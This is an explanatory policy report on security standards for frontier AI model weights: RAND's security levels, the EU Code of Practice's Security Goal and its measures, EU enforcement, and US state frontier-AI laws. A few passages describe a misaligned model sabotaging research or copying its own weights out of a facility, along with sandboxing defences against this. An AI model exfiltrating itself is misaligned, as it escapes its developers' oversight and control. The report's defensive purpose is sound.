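# Self-Set and Prescribed Security Standards for AI Model Weights as a Measure of Diligence

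## What a weight security standard has to settle

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A weight security standard sets out how a developer should protect them from theft. Laws on frontier AI (models that match or exceed the most capable ones of their time) require developers to protect their weights, but most of these laws let the developer decide how strong the protection has to be. The result is a self-set standard, which the developer writes. A prescribed standard comes from a government, a treaty or an outside standards body. The difference is clearest after a theft, when a regulator, a court or a foreign government wants to know whether the developer took enough care.

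### Why the theft of weights is final

Much of the vocabulary in this field comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), a non-profit US research organisation. The study drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. RAND focused on weights because they are the product of expensive training, which takes scarce computing hardware, huge datasets and skilled staff. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights needs only hardware to run the model and its architecture, the arrangement of its parts. Running the model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (fragments of words), and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

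The thief also escapes the developer's supervision. A firm that serves its model over the internet can refuse dangerous requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. It also can't recall the copy. A firm can reset a stolen password or patch a flaw, but stolen weights keep working, and each holder can duplicate them at almost no cost. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Any care the law requires of a developer must therefore come before the theft.

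Frontier model weights are easier to protect because they are so large. An engineer can memorise an architecture, but frontier weights run to terabytes, and most people who work with them never need to read the whole file. A firm can keep few copies and monitor the routes by which they could leave.

Even perfect security for model weights would protect only part of what a rival may want. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes Chinese firms that sent millions of requests to American models and trained their own models on the answers. This kind of distillation copies a model's abilities without access to its weights, so encrypting the weights does not stop it.

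### Who might steal them

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, from guessing passwords and bribing staff to armed break-in and military takeover. Some are cheap, such as using a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Others require a stock of zero-days, which are software flaws still unknown to the vendor. Well-funded state services develop zero-days and use them repeatedly.

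The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about much, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee already has a badge and a login, and an outside hacker who takes over the employee's laptop gets the login too. States can combine these routes. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

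The model itself is also a possible attacker. A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) treat such a model as a distinct form of insider threat that might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the facility. They expect defences against foreign states to cover much of this danger, and their draft contains no controls specific to misaligned models.

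Sorting attackers by size and budget has become harder since 2024 because AI models now do part of the attacker's work. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model from its rival Anthropic, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). A standard that names "criminals" as the attacker to stop may require stronger security each year, even if its wording stays the same.

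### Target, controls and assurance

A standard for weights can specify three separate things. The security target is the kind of attacker the protection should withstand. Controls are the protective measures, such as encrypting stored weights or limiting who can read them. Assurance is the evidence that the controls work, which might come from an audit, an inspection or a test attack.

A law that only required developers to encrypt their stored weights would specify a control but leave the target open, because encryption appears at several levels on RAND's scale of protection. At the lowest level, RAND asks only for best-effort encryption. At the next, the firm must hold all the keys in a dedicated management system. Near the top, RAND adds confidential computing, in which special hardware shields the weights even while the chip is using them. A firm at any of these levels would comply with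 the law, though the weakest version would stop little more than an amateur. The law would also leave assurance open, because it wouldn't require anyone outside the firm to check that the encryption is switched on.

A legislator could instead require protection against organised criminals without listing any measures. Two firms might then reach quite different views of what such criminals can do. The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists measures but has each signatory define the attacker in its own Security Goal.

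### Certainty against adaptability

The wording of a requirement determines how much the firm must decide for itself. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, written for RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care and sorted their requirements into types.

- **Prescriptive** requirements specify how a firm must implement a measure. For weights, such a rule might name the encryption method and the people who may hold the keys.
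- **Outcome-based** requirements state the objective and leave the means to the firm. An example would be a rule that no single employee can remove a copy of the weights.
- **Risk-informed** requirements match protection to the particular threats that a firm or sector faces, so a firm with greater exposure owes more.

Many regimes are hybrids. US rules for chemical plants, for instance, applied only to sites that held enough dangerous material, and set objectives for those sites.

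Prescriptive rules mainly set controls. An outcome-based rule can set the target if it specifies an attacker. A risk-informed rule may leave even the target to the firm, because the firm usually writes the risk assessment that determines everything else. None of these types of rule settles assurance, which Mitch and colleagues treat as a separate element of a regime.

Prescriptive rules offer certainty, because a firm knows what it has to do and an inspector can check whether the firm did it. Another argument for them is that a company will spend more readily on security if it trusts that its rivals must bear the same cost. But several people whom Mitch and colleagues interviewed found prescriptive rules too rigid, or warned that firms meet the listed requirements and assume they are secure. For example, requiring a perimeter fence makes little sense for a university laboratory with dangerous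 chemicals on an open campus, where locks on one building would do more.

Rigidity is a bigger problem for frontier AI because the available tools change so quickly. In mid-2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly regarded confidential computing as the next strategic step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it not ready for production use. Legislators drawing up a list of compulsory measures that summer would have had to either require a technology that firms could not reliably buy or omit it and soon amend the list.

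Flexible rules avoid both mistakes, but a firm under commercial pressure may use its discretion to spend too little on security. Mitch and colleagues therefore think it critical that an overseer review and approve the firm's security plan. But such reviews require a more expert regulator, depend on the reviewer's subjective idea of "sufficient", and are slow and hard to extend to many firms.

How much security each approach provides in practice remains uncertain. Mitch and colleagues could not rank them because firms under these regimes publish too little about their security performance. Their evidence on assurance is firmer. The US Defense Department at first let contractors vouch for their own compliance with its cybersecurity rules, and a 2019 audit of a sample found contractors without basics such as multifactor authentication. Those contractors had a prescribed list of controls, which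 suggests that prescribing controls achieves little if firms also certify their own compliance.

### RAND's five security levels

General cybersecurity frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own requirements. RAND considered this reasonable when a firm would bear most of the losses from a breach itself, but saw a problem when a breach would harm society, because firms can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security requires. It therefore proposed a common scale, SL1 to SL5, which ranks protection by the attackers it should stop.

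To build the scale, RAND defined five classes of attacker by their resources and skills. Experts then estimated, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how feasible each of the 38 attack routes was for each class. RAND generally placed a control at the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the route that the control blocks. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for one or both of the state-level classes, so they matter only to firms that worry about states. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and RAND adjusted the final lists in further rounds with the experts.

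| Level | Attacker it should stop | A typical control | A typical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and access only for those who need it | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices | Compulsory external reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | A software interface through which staff use the weights with less risk of copying | Attacks by an elite outside team, including simulated insiders |
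| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave | Repeated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network | A proactive search for undiscovered flaws |

The levels are cumulative. Modern cloud services and commercial security products largely provide SL1. SL2 consists of industry best practice applied everywhere, but it doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND describes as one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 does cover them, so the designer has to assume that the attacker already has some access. The firm therefore limits the people and programs that can reach the weights and adds a second, independent layer of defence.

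At SL4 the firm stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. For example, if a physical device limits output to one megabit per second, a one-terabyte file takes about three months to leave, even if the attacker controls all the software. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them highly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate users. SL5 adds protection equivalent to that for the most closely guarded classified information and calls for eight independent layers. RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

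The definitions are hedged. An SL3 system can "likely" thwart its attackers, and for an SL5 system, a person could plausibly claim that it would thwart *most* top-priority operations. So a successful theft by a major state would not by itself prove that a developer had fallen short of SL5.

Experts also agree less about the higher levels. RAND's interviewees largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On the two highest levels, their views ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. This makes the scale less useful for judging security against the threats that worry governments most.

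The scale has no legal force of its own. RAND described its lists of controls as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offered them for information only. The scale also doesn't specify which level a given model needs. A law or contract could adopt the scale, but somebody would still have to choose the level and decide who checks that the developer meets it.

A dispute in December 2026 shows what happens when two sides share a security scale but have no agreed way to prove a company's position on it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic disputed the assessments because RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.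 There was little disagreement about the target, since Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using novel chains of zero-days, and that no frontier developer met that bar.

### Work on the scale since 2024

Most of the later effort has gone into SL5. Engineers and security strategists founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit, in March 2025 and published a preliminary draft standard, version 0.1, a year later. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe the attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with state infrastructure and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on what takes longest, such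 as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

Its controls are far more specific than RAND's. Work on protected models happens on a network with no outside connection. The weights on that network are kept in "Weight Enclaves", each within a single building, where only tested and signed code may run. A physical cap limits how much data can leave an enclave, and any larger transfer must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these controls might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. They also leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever suffice without government help.

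Even this detailed draft leaves important decisions to the developer. The developer sets the capability thresholds above which a model requires SL5 protection. For secure facilities, the draft adapts US government rules for rooms that hold classified information, but has the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit them. It therefore prescribes the target and many controls but leaves part of the assurance to the developer. The draft also falls between a self-set and a prescribed standard, because an outside body wrote it with the participation of security staff from AI companies. Its acknowledgements include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer.

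Governments have moved more slowly. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general catalogue of controls, on which the SL5 draft builds. In July 2026 it issued the first public draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which sets out threats and basic recommendations. Private bodies may use the document voluntarily. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, staff and supply chains to other work. NIST presents it as groundwork for later guidelines. The Foundation for American Innovation's gap analysis, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, proposes starting from NIST's strictest set of controls and recording where AI hardware needs something different, as a stopgap until a standard specific to AI data centres exists.

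RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the method from model weights to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems, and proposes five "insight security levels" on the same pattern. RAND again calls the framework descriptive rather than prescriptive. Some of the researchers behind the original scale have gone further, and their proposal for the think tank IFP calls for a national sprint towards SL5.

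### Due diligence and the missing benchmark

Lawyers have long used due diligence to judge conduct when no rule spells out each step. It is a duty to take the care that the circumstances require. Because this is a duty of conduct rather than of result, a developer that took such care has met it even if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights. States may likewise owe other states a degree of care in supervising private companies.

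A duty of diligence suits weight security, since nobody can promise that the strongest attackers will fail. But judging whether a developer or state did too little requires a benchmark for care. With a prescribed standard, at least part of that benchmark is written down before the theft. With a self-set standard, the obvious document to consult is the developer's own, which is easy to meet if the firm promised little. A judge might instead look at what comparable firms do, but they wrote their own standards too, and each has a commercial reason not to spend more than its least careful rival.

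The difficulty grows across borders. Suppose two states each require their developers to follow security policies that the developers write themselves. Firms in one state aim to stop intelligence agencies, while firms in the other aim to stop common criminals. Both states can report full compliance. If weights stolen from a firm in the second state then cause harm abroad, what benchmark is left for judging how much care the firm and its government took?

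## The EU Code of Practice: the developer names the attacker, the Code lists the measures

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity protection for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and presumes a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. It does not define "adequate". A recital in its preamble mentions securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets, but specifies neither an attacker nor a level of protection.

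The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, is voluntary, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months drafting its safety and security chapter, with feedback from AI developers and civil society. Under this chapter, each developer names the attackers it means to stop, subject to a minimum that the Code sets. It then applies the measures the Code lists, or others that achieve the same result.

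### What signing changes

Developers need not sign the Code. They may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other appropriate methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing gives a firm a ready-made way to demonstrate compliance, but the Code's first objective states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of it. The Commission could therefore in principle find that a firm had carried out every listed measure and still had inadequate security. A harmonised standard, which European standards bodies would write, would protect a firm better, because the Act presumes that developers who meet one comply.

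A firm that doesn't sign the Code has the same duty under Article 55, and the Code will probably still affect how the Commission judges it. According to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs the Commission's assessment of the alternatives that non-signatories adopt. In July 2025, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard of practice that might shape expectations worldwide. On that view, the Code could serve as a benchmark for non-signatories too.

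Most of the best-known developers agreed to sign the Code. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic committed to signing on 30 July 2025, and that Meta refused. A year later, OpenAI publicly described how its safety and security work matched the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

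### The Security Goal and its minimum attacker

Commitment 6 of the Code deals with theft. To be "adequate", protection must keep the risks from theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release "acceptable". But under Commitment 4 each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for the main risks, and its general safety framework must describe the security that each tier would require. A developer has therefore made one judgement about tolerable risk before it says anything about attackers.

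Measure 6.1 then requires the signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the "threat actors" its protection is intended to withstand. These must include non-state external threats, insider threats and "other expected threat actors". When defining the goal, the signatory must take into account at least the current and expected capabilities of its models.

Read alone, this measure seems to leave the security target to the firm. The glossary narrows the choice considerably. Samwald and colleagues define "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, so a signatory can't leave any of the three groups out. They also put numbers on the non-state attacker:

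- It is roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals.
- It spends several months and up to €1 million on the operation.
- It already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access to the target organisation.

These figures closely follow RAND's description of the crime syndicates that SL3 should stop. The definition of insiders is also broad. It covers senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy out their own weights, and it includes accidental leaks. A signatory whose Security Goal covered only amateurs would clearly breach Measure 6.1.

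Above this minimum the Code gives much less guidance. Neither Measure 6.1 nor the glossary mentions foreign intelligence services. The Code covers them only as "other expected threat actors", and the developer makes the first judgement about whom to expect. In late 2026 a frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it expects no state to try to steal its weights, given what former US officials told Congress that summer about Chinese efforts to steal technology. But a firm that names states must then implement measures that protect against them, and RAND doubted that anyone could yet stop the most capable states. Firms therefore have a reason to describe state attackers narrowly, for instance as groups that use only known techniques.

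The wording also does not specify how reliably the protection must work. A Security Goal lists attackers whom the measures are "intended to protect against". Two firms could write the same sentence in their Security Goals, though one may read this phrase as stopping nearly every attempt by such an attacker and the other as making an attempt expensive.

### The 25 objectives

Measure 6.2 requires each signatory to implement appropriate measures to meet its Security Goal, including those in Appendix 4. The appendix groups 25 objectives under five headings and lists a measure for each. For example, the objective of accountability over all stored copies of the weights is paired with a secure internal registry of every device and location that holds one. A signatory may replace a listed measure because of how it is organised or what systems it runs, but the replacement must achieve the same objective.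 In the terms Mitch and colleagues used for US security rules, Appendix 4 is prescriptive by default and outcome-based where a firm substitutes its own measure.

**General security** accounts for four objectives. The measures are common in well-run companies: multi-factor login, strong passwords, email filters against phishing, a policy on removable media, and regular software updates. Some are quite detailed, such as the requirements that firms keep guest networks separate from the work network and protect wireless networks to the same standard as wired ones.

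**Protection of unreleased weights** has six measures. Besides the registry, the firm needs access management on every device that stores weights, with an alert when someone copies them to an unmanaged device. It must encrypt weights in storage and in transit with at least 256-bit security and keep the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to hold secrets. It may decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The remaining measures are confidential computing and restricted entry to data centres, with regular inspections for unauthorised people or devices.

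The Code lists four measures for protecting interfaces to the weights. The firm must explicitly authorise each person and piece of software that needs access, and review those permissions at least every six months. Any software interface with access to the weights must pass a thorough review by a security team, an automated review as strict as the firm's strictest for other sensitive code, or both. The firm must also harden these interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. Finally, it must restrict the number of people who can reach the weights by any less protected route.

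The Code lists four measures against **insider threats**. The firm must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights, and it must train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The other two measures deal partly with the models themselves. Sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, should keep a model from copying itself out, and checks on training data should reveal tampering.

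**Assurance** has seven measures, the most of any group. They include outside security reviews, red-teaming (test attacks on the firm's own defences), rewards for members of the public who report flaws, and periodic tests of staff integrity. The firm must also give outsiders a secure way to report problems, install intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and keep a security team to respond to alerts.

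The Code therefore prescribes more controls than its reputation as a flexible, voluntary document suggests. An inspector could check many of them without knowing the firm's Security Goal. For example, the inspector could check whether the firm has a registry of copies of the weights and whether it reviewed its access permissions in the past six months. If thieves took weights from a server missing from the registry, a regulator could identify a specific failure without first deciding which attacker the firm should have planned for.

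### Where "as appropriate" reopens a fixed rule

Five of the 25 listed measures contain the words "as appropriate", and two of those concern the weights directly. One calls for confidential computing "as appropriate", which is understandable because RAND judged the technology unready for production use in 2024. The other is stranger because it combines the phrase with "always", requiring firms to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". A strict reader would take "as appropriate" to cover only the method of encryption, which must provide at least 256-bit security. But a firm with an unencrypted copy could argue that encryption was not appropriate for that copy.

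The other three qualifiers all concern assurance. Outside reviews, red-teaming and public rewards for finding flaws each apply "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks". The objective calls for independent validation only "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the firm makes the initial judgement about its own staff. A large developer with a respected security team could therefore conclude that it needs no outside review, although RAND had included compulsory external reviews at a level as low as SL2.

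The Code is stricter about testing models for dangerous capabilities than about security, where it does not require independent evaluators by default. When a signatory tests a model for dangerous capabilities, it must normally use qualified independent evaluators as well as its own. It can skip this only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable.

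The Code's glossary limits how loosely a firm can interpret "appropriate". It defines the word as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best for assessing and mitigating risk at a given time. The industry therefore helps set its own benchmark, but the definition refers to the best methods that developers accept, so the least careful firm's habits should not set the level. A recital adds that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice.

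It is hard to find out which measures developers accept, since much of their security work is secret. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists, for each measure in an earlier draft of the Code, the relevant passages from leading companies' public documents. This method can show what firms have said they do, but it cannot establish whether the controls work or uncover practices that firms keep confidential.

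Other measures are unqualified but set no numerical limit. For example, the Code lists output limits as a way to harden interfaces but doesn't specify a maximum rate. Transferring a terabyte of weights takes months at one megabit per second and a little over two hours at one gigabit per second, yet a firm with either limit could report that it limits output. Measure 6.2 also lets a signatory introduce its measures in stages as a model's capabilities grow, so weights from early in training may have weaker protection than the finished model.

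### Justifying the choice to the AI Office

The developer has to defend these decisions to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Measure 7.3 requires a Model Report that describes the Security Goal and all the security measures, and explains how those measures meet the goal. If the developer replaced a listed measure, it must justify how the substitute achieves the objective. It must also state how far its security aligns with international standards or other guidance. The Code gives RAND's study of model weights as the example, but doesn't require signatories to reach a particular level on RAND's scale.

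The report is due by the time the firm places the model on the EU market. A firm that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one. The duty to protect the weights starts earlier because it covers the model's whole lifecycle. Before launch, the AI Office should have the firm's general safety framework, but this describes security only at a high level. Firms must update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. Small and medium-sized firms may give less detail if they lack the capacity for more.

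Outsiders may learn little from any of this. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information. Firms have good reason to withhold details of their defences that could help thieves, but as a result the AI Office may be the only body able to compare rival developers' Security Goals. A foreign government whose citizens were harmed by a theft could not count on seeing the firm's goal.

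The Code also requires signatories to report a theft. Samwald and colleagues class the removal of weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, as a serious cybersecurity breach when they set the reporting deadlines. A signatory must send an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved, updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes a root-cause analysis, which covers any safeguards that failed or that the attacker bypassed. Signatories recognise in a recital that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The AI Office could compare the final report with the firm's earlier justification of its Security Goal, which would give better evidence of diligence than either document alone.

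### How another firm's release can end the duty

Commitment 6 applies to models with systemic risk, except those whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights are publicly available for download. The exemption makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model weaker than one anyone can download. Without it, developers would have to keep spending money to protect obsolete models.

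But this means a developer's duty depends on what other firms do. Suppose a signatory holds the weights of a year-old model, and another company publishes the weights of a better one. The signatory then no longer has to meet any of the Code's 25 objectives for the older model, although neither that model nor the signatory's security has changed. In practice the exemption is permanent, since nobody can recall published weights. The Code still covers the signatory's newer models as long as they are better than any model with published weights.

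The Code doesn't explain how to decide that one model is "inferior" to another. A model may score lower on most tests and still be better at finding software flaws, which may be the skill a thief wants. Elsewhere, a firm that wants lighter treatment for a model because it resembles a safe one must show that the model's benchmark scores are no higher than the safe model's, look for other relevant differences, and allow a margin for error. The exemption from Commitment 6 has no comparable test. The glossary specifies that such comparisons concern a single version of a model, so a firm should not treat every version as exempt because one is. The AI Office could also rely on the recital that the Code should be interpreted in light of its purpose of reducing systemic risk.

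A leak is a harder case because the exemption requires that weights be publicly available for download, but not that their developer chose to publish them. If thieves stole a leading model and posted it online, every signatory with a weaker model could argue that its own duty had ended. RAND's examples of leaked models suggest that this is a realistic possibility. On that reading, one developer's poor security would remove the security standard for competitors with weaker models.

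Even then, Article 55 would apply. The Code is a guide to the Act and can't repeal any part of it, so the Commission could argue that a model needs adequate protection even if the Code exempts it. But the Commission would have to make that case without relying on the Code's list of measures, and against a signatory that had followed the Code.

### From RAND SL3 to the Security Goal

The earlier *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025) instead set the security goal itself, requiring signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". This minimum applied to every area, from general cybersecurity to insider threats. The controls listed under each area, such as a registry of devices or background checks, were only "illustrative examples". If a signatory reasonably foresaw attacks by the leading state-backed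 groups that SL4 addresses, it had to research and implement protection in line with SL4.

| | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum attacker | Well-resourced non-state attackers and insiders, at RAND SL3 or equivalent | Ten professionals with up to €1 million, and insiders |
| Stronger attackers | SL4 or equivalent if the firm reasonably foresees them | "Other expected threat actors", with no level attached |
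| Controls | Illustrative examples | Listed measures, or substitutes that achieve the same objective |
| Technical standards | Measures must accord with current standards | The firm reports how far it aligns with standards or guidance |
| Outside security reviews | An example, "as necessary" | "As appropriate", if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Training code and algorithmic insights | Covered as "associated assets" | Not named in Commitment 6 |
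| Models weaker than a public one | No exemption in the security commitment | Exempt |

The drafters explained that they arrived at SL3 after receiving feedback that the second draft, of December 2024, was too prescriptive. That draft had relied more on specific security measures. They adopted what they called an outcome-based approach, which fixed the level of protection and left firms free to choose tools and techniques. Four months later, the final text reversed this by dropping the named level and turning many of the examples into default requirements.

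The second change came with no comparable explanation. In a statement published with the final text and reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but do not discuss SL3. One plausible difficulty is that RAND had not meant its scale as a compliance regime. A European regulator enforcing SL3 would have had to interpret a document that a private American organisation wrote and could revise. The Code avoids that dependence by defining the attacker in its own glossary.

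The final text no longer names SL3, but its minimum attacker is still roughly the adversary that SL3 should stop. Losing the link to SL4 matters more, because a developer that foresees attacks by leading state groups now has to write its own description of the protection it owes. The third draft would have given it a public description, even if experts disagreed about the details. The narrower scope also matters, because a thief with the training code and design knowledge may be able to build a similar model without the weights.

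### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties under Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

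Weight security was among the first things the Office asked about. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests were meant above all to find out how developers prevent humans or AI from stealing the model. She also wanted to know what access they give outside evaluators and how they respond to outside security recommendations. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a firm doesn't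 answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine it for failing to reply.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers before the Office, described the Office's approach before August as very cooperative. The requests mark a change, but they only gather information and do not settle whether a particular Security Goal was too low.

The Office has few people for that work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the Code had called for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit and 200 across the team implementing the Act. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 developers would fall under the systemic-risk rules, and warned that hundreds of models might soon pass the computing threshold. A small team can examine a dozen Security Goals closely,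 but probably not several dozen, each with its own substitutes for the listed measures.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the Office enforces against definitions it has little power over, because developers still partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She thinks access alone would not solve this, even if the EU adopted a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside the companies. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible without dictating them. GovAI found a similar problem with evaluations of biological risks, which are hard to compare because developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats.

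For weight security, the criticism is strongest on attackers above the Code's minimum and the need for outside review. It is weaker for the rest of Appendix 4, where the Office can check a firm's practice against objectives the firm did not write. The Office could also reduce the uncertainty by issuing guidance, since signatories have agreed that the Code must be read together with such guidance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October report on who inside a company should manage systemic risk, is a model for this. It interprets a part of the Code that is full of words like "appropriate" and turns it into a detailed checklist. A similar document on Commitment 6 could set out when a developer should expect state attackers and when it needs an outside review.

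The July 2025 text still appears to be in use. The Commission's October report interprets it under its original numbering, and in December 2026 Mätzler still described the choice as signing the Code or complying with its three chapters in another way. The third draft said the Code might serve until a harmonised standard arrives, but neither the report nor Mätzler mentions such a standard for weight security. The chairs recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A two-year schedule would put the first review in July 2027.

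## California, New York and Illinois: the developer's own framework becomes binding

Three US states have laws on the security of frontier model weights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) dates from September 2025, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act reuse much of its text. The EU Code of Practice sets a minimum level of attacker that developers must defend against and lists 25 security objectives. The state laws do neither, but they require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and penalise those that depart from it. A firm could once drop a voluntary security policy without legal consequences, but a state attorney general can now sue it for failing to follow its own framework.

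### What section 22757.12 requires

The main duty comes from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a frontier AI framework. The duty applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (ten times the EU's threshold) and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. The seventh is the protection of "unreleased model weights" against anyone inside or outside the company who might alter or transfer them without permission.

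This clause distinguishes insiders from outsiders but doesn't specify how skilled or well funded either might be. A firm could plan for a disgruntled employee with an ordinary login or for a senior engineer working for a foreign intelligence service, and either would be an internal party. The clause lists no controls, so a firm doesn't have to encrypt its weights unless it commits to doing so in its framework. Another item on the list covers the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and it too only requires the firm to describe its approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), its analysis of the near-final bill, that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and that developers need only explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

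The word "unreleased" is ambiguous because the act defines "deploy" but not "release". The more natural reading is that the clause covers any weights the firm hasn't published, including those of a model that customers use over the internet. But the same section uses "release date" for the day a model comes out, so a firm could argue that the clause covers a model's weights only until launch. That reading would exclude the weights of every commercial model already in use.

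Smaller companies have no duty to describe their weight security. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million must publish a short transparency report, with items such as the model's supported languages and intended uses. Industry groups seeking amendments to the bill objected to this revenue test. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, and its weights would be as useful to a thief as a larger rival's.

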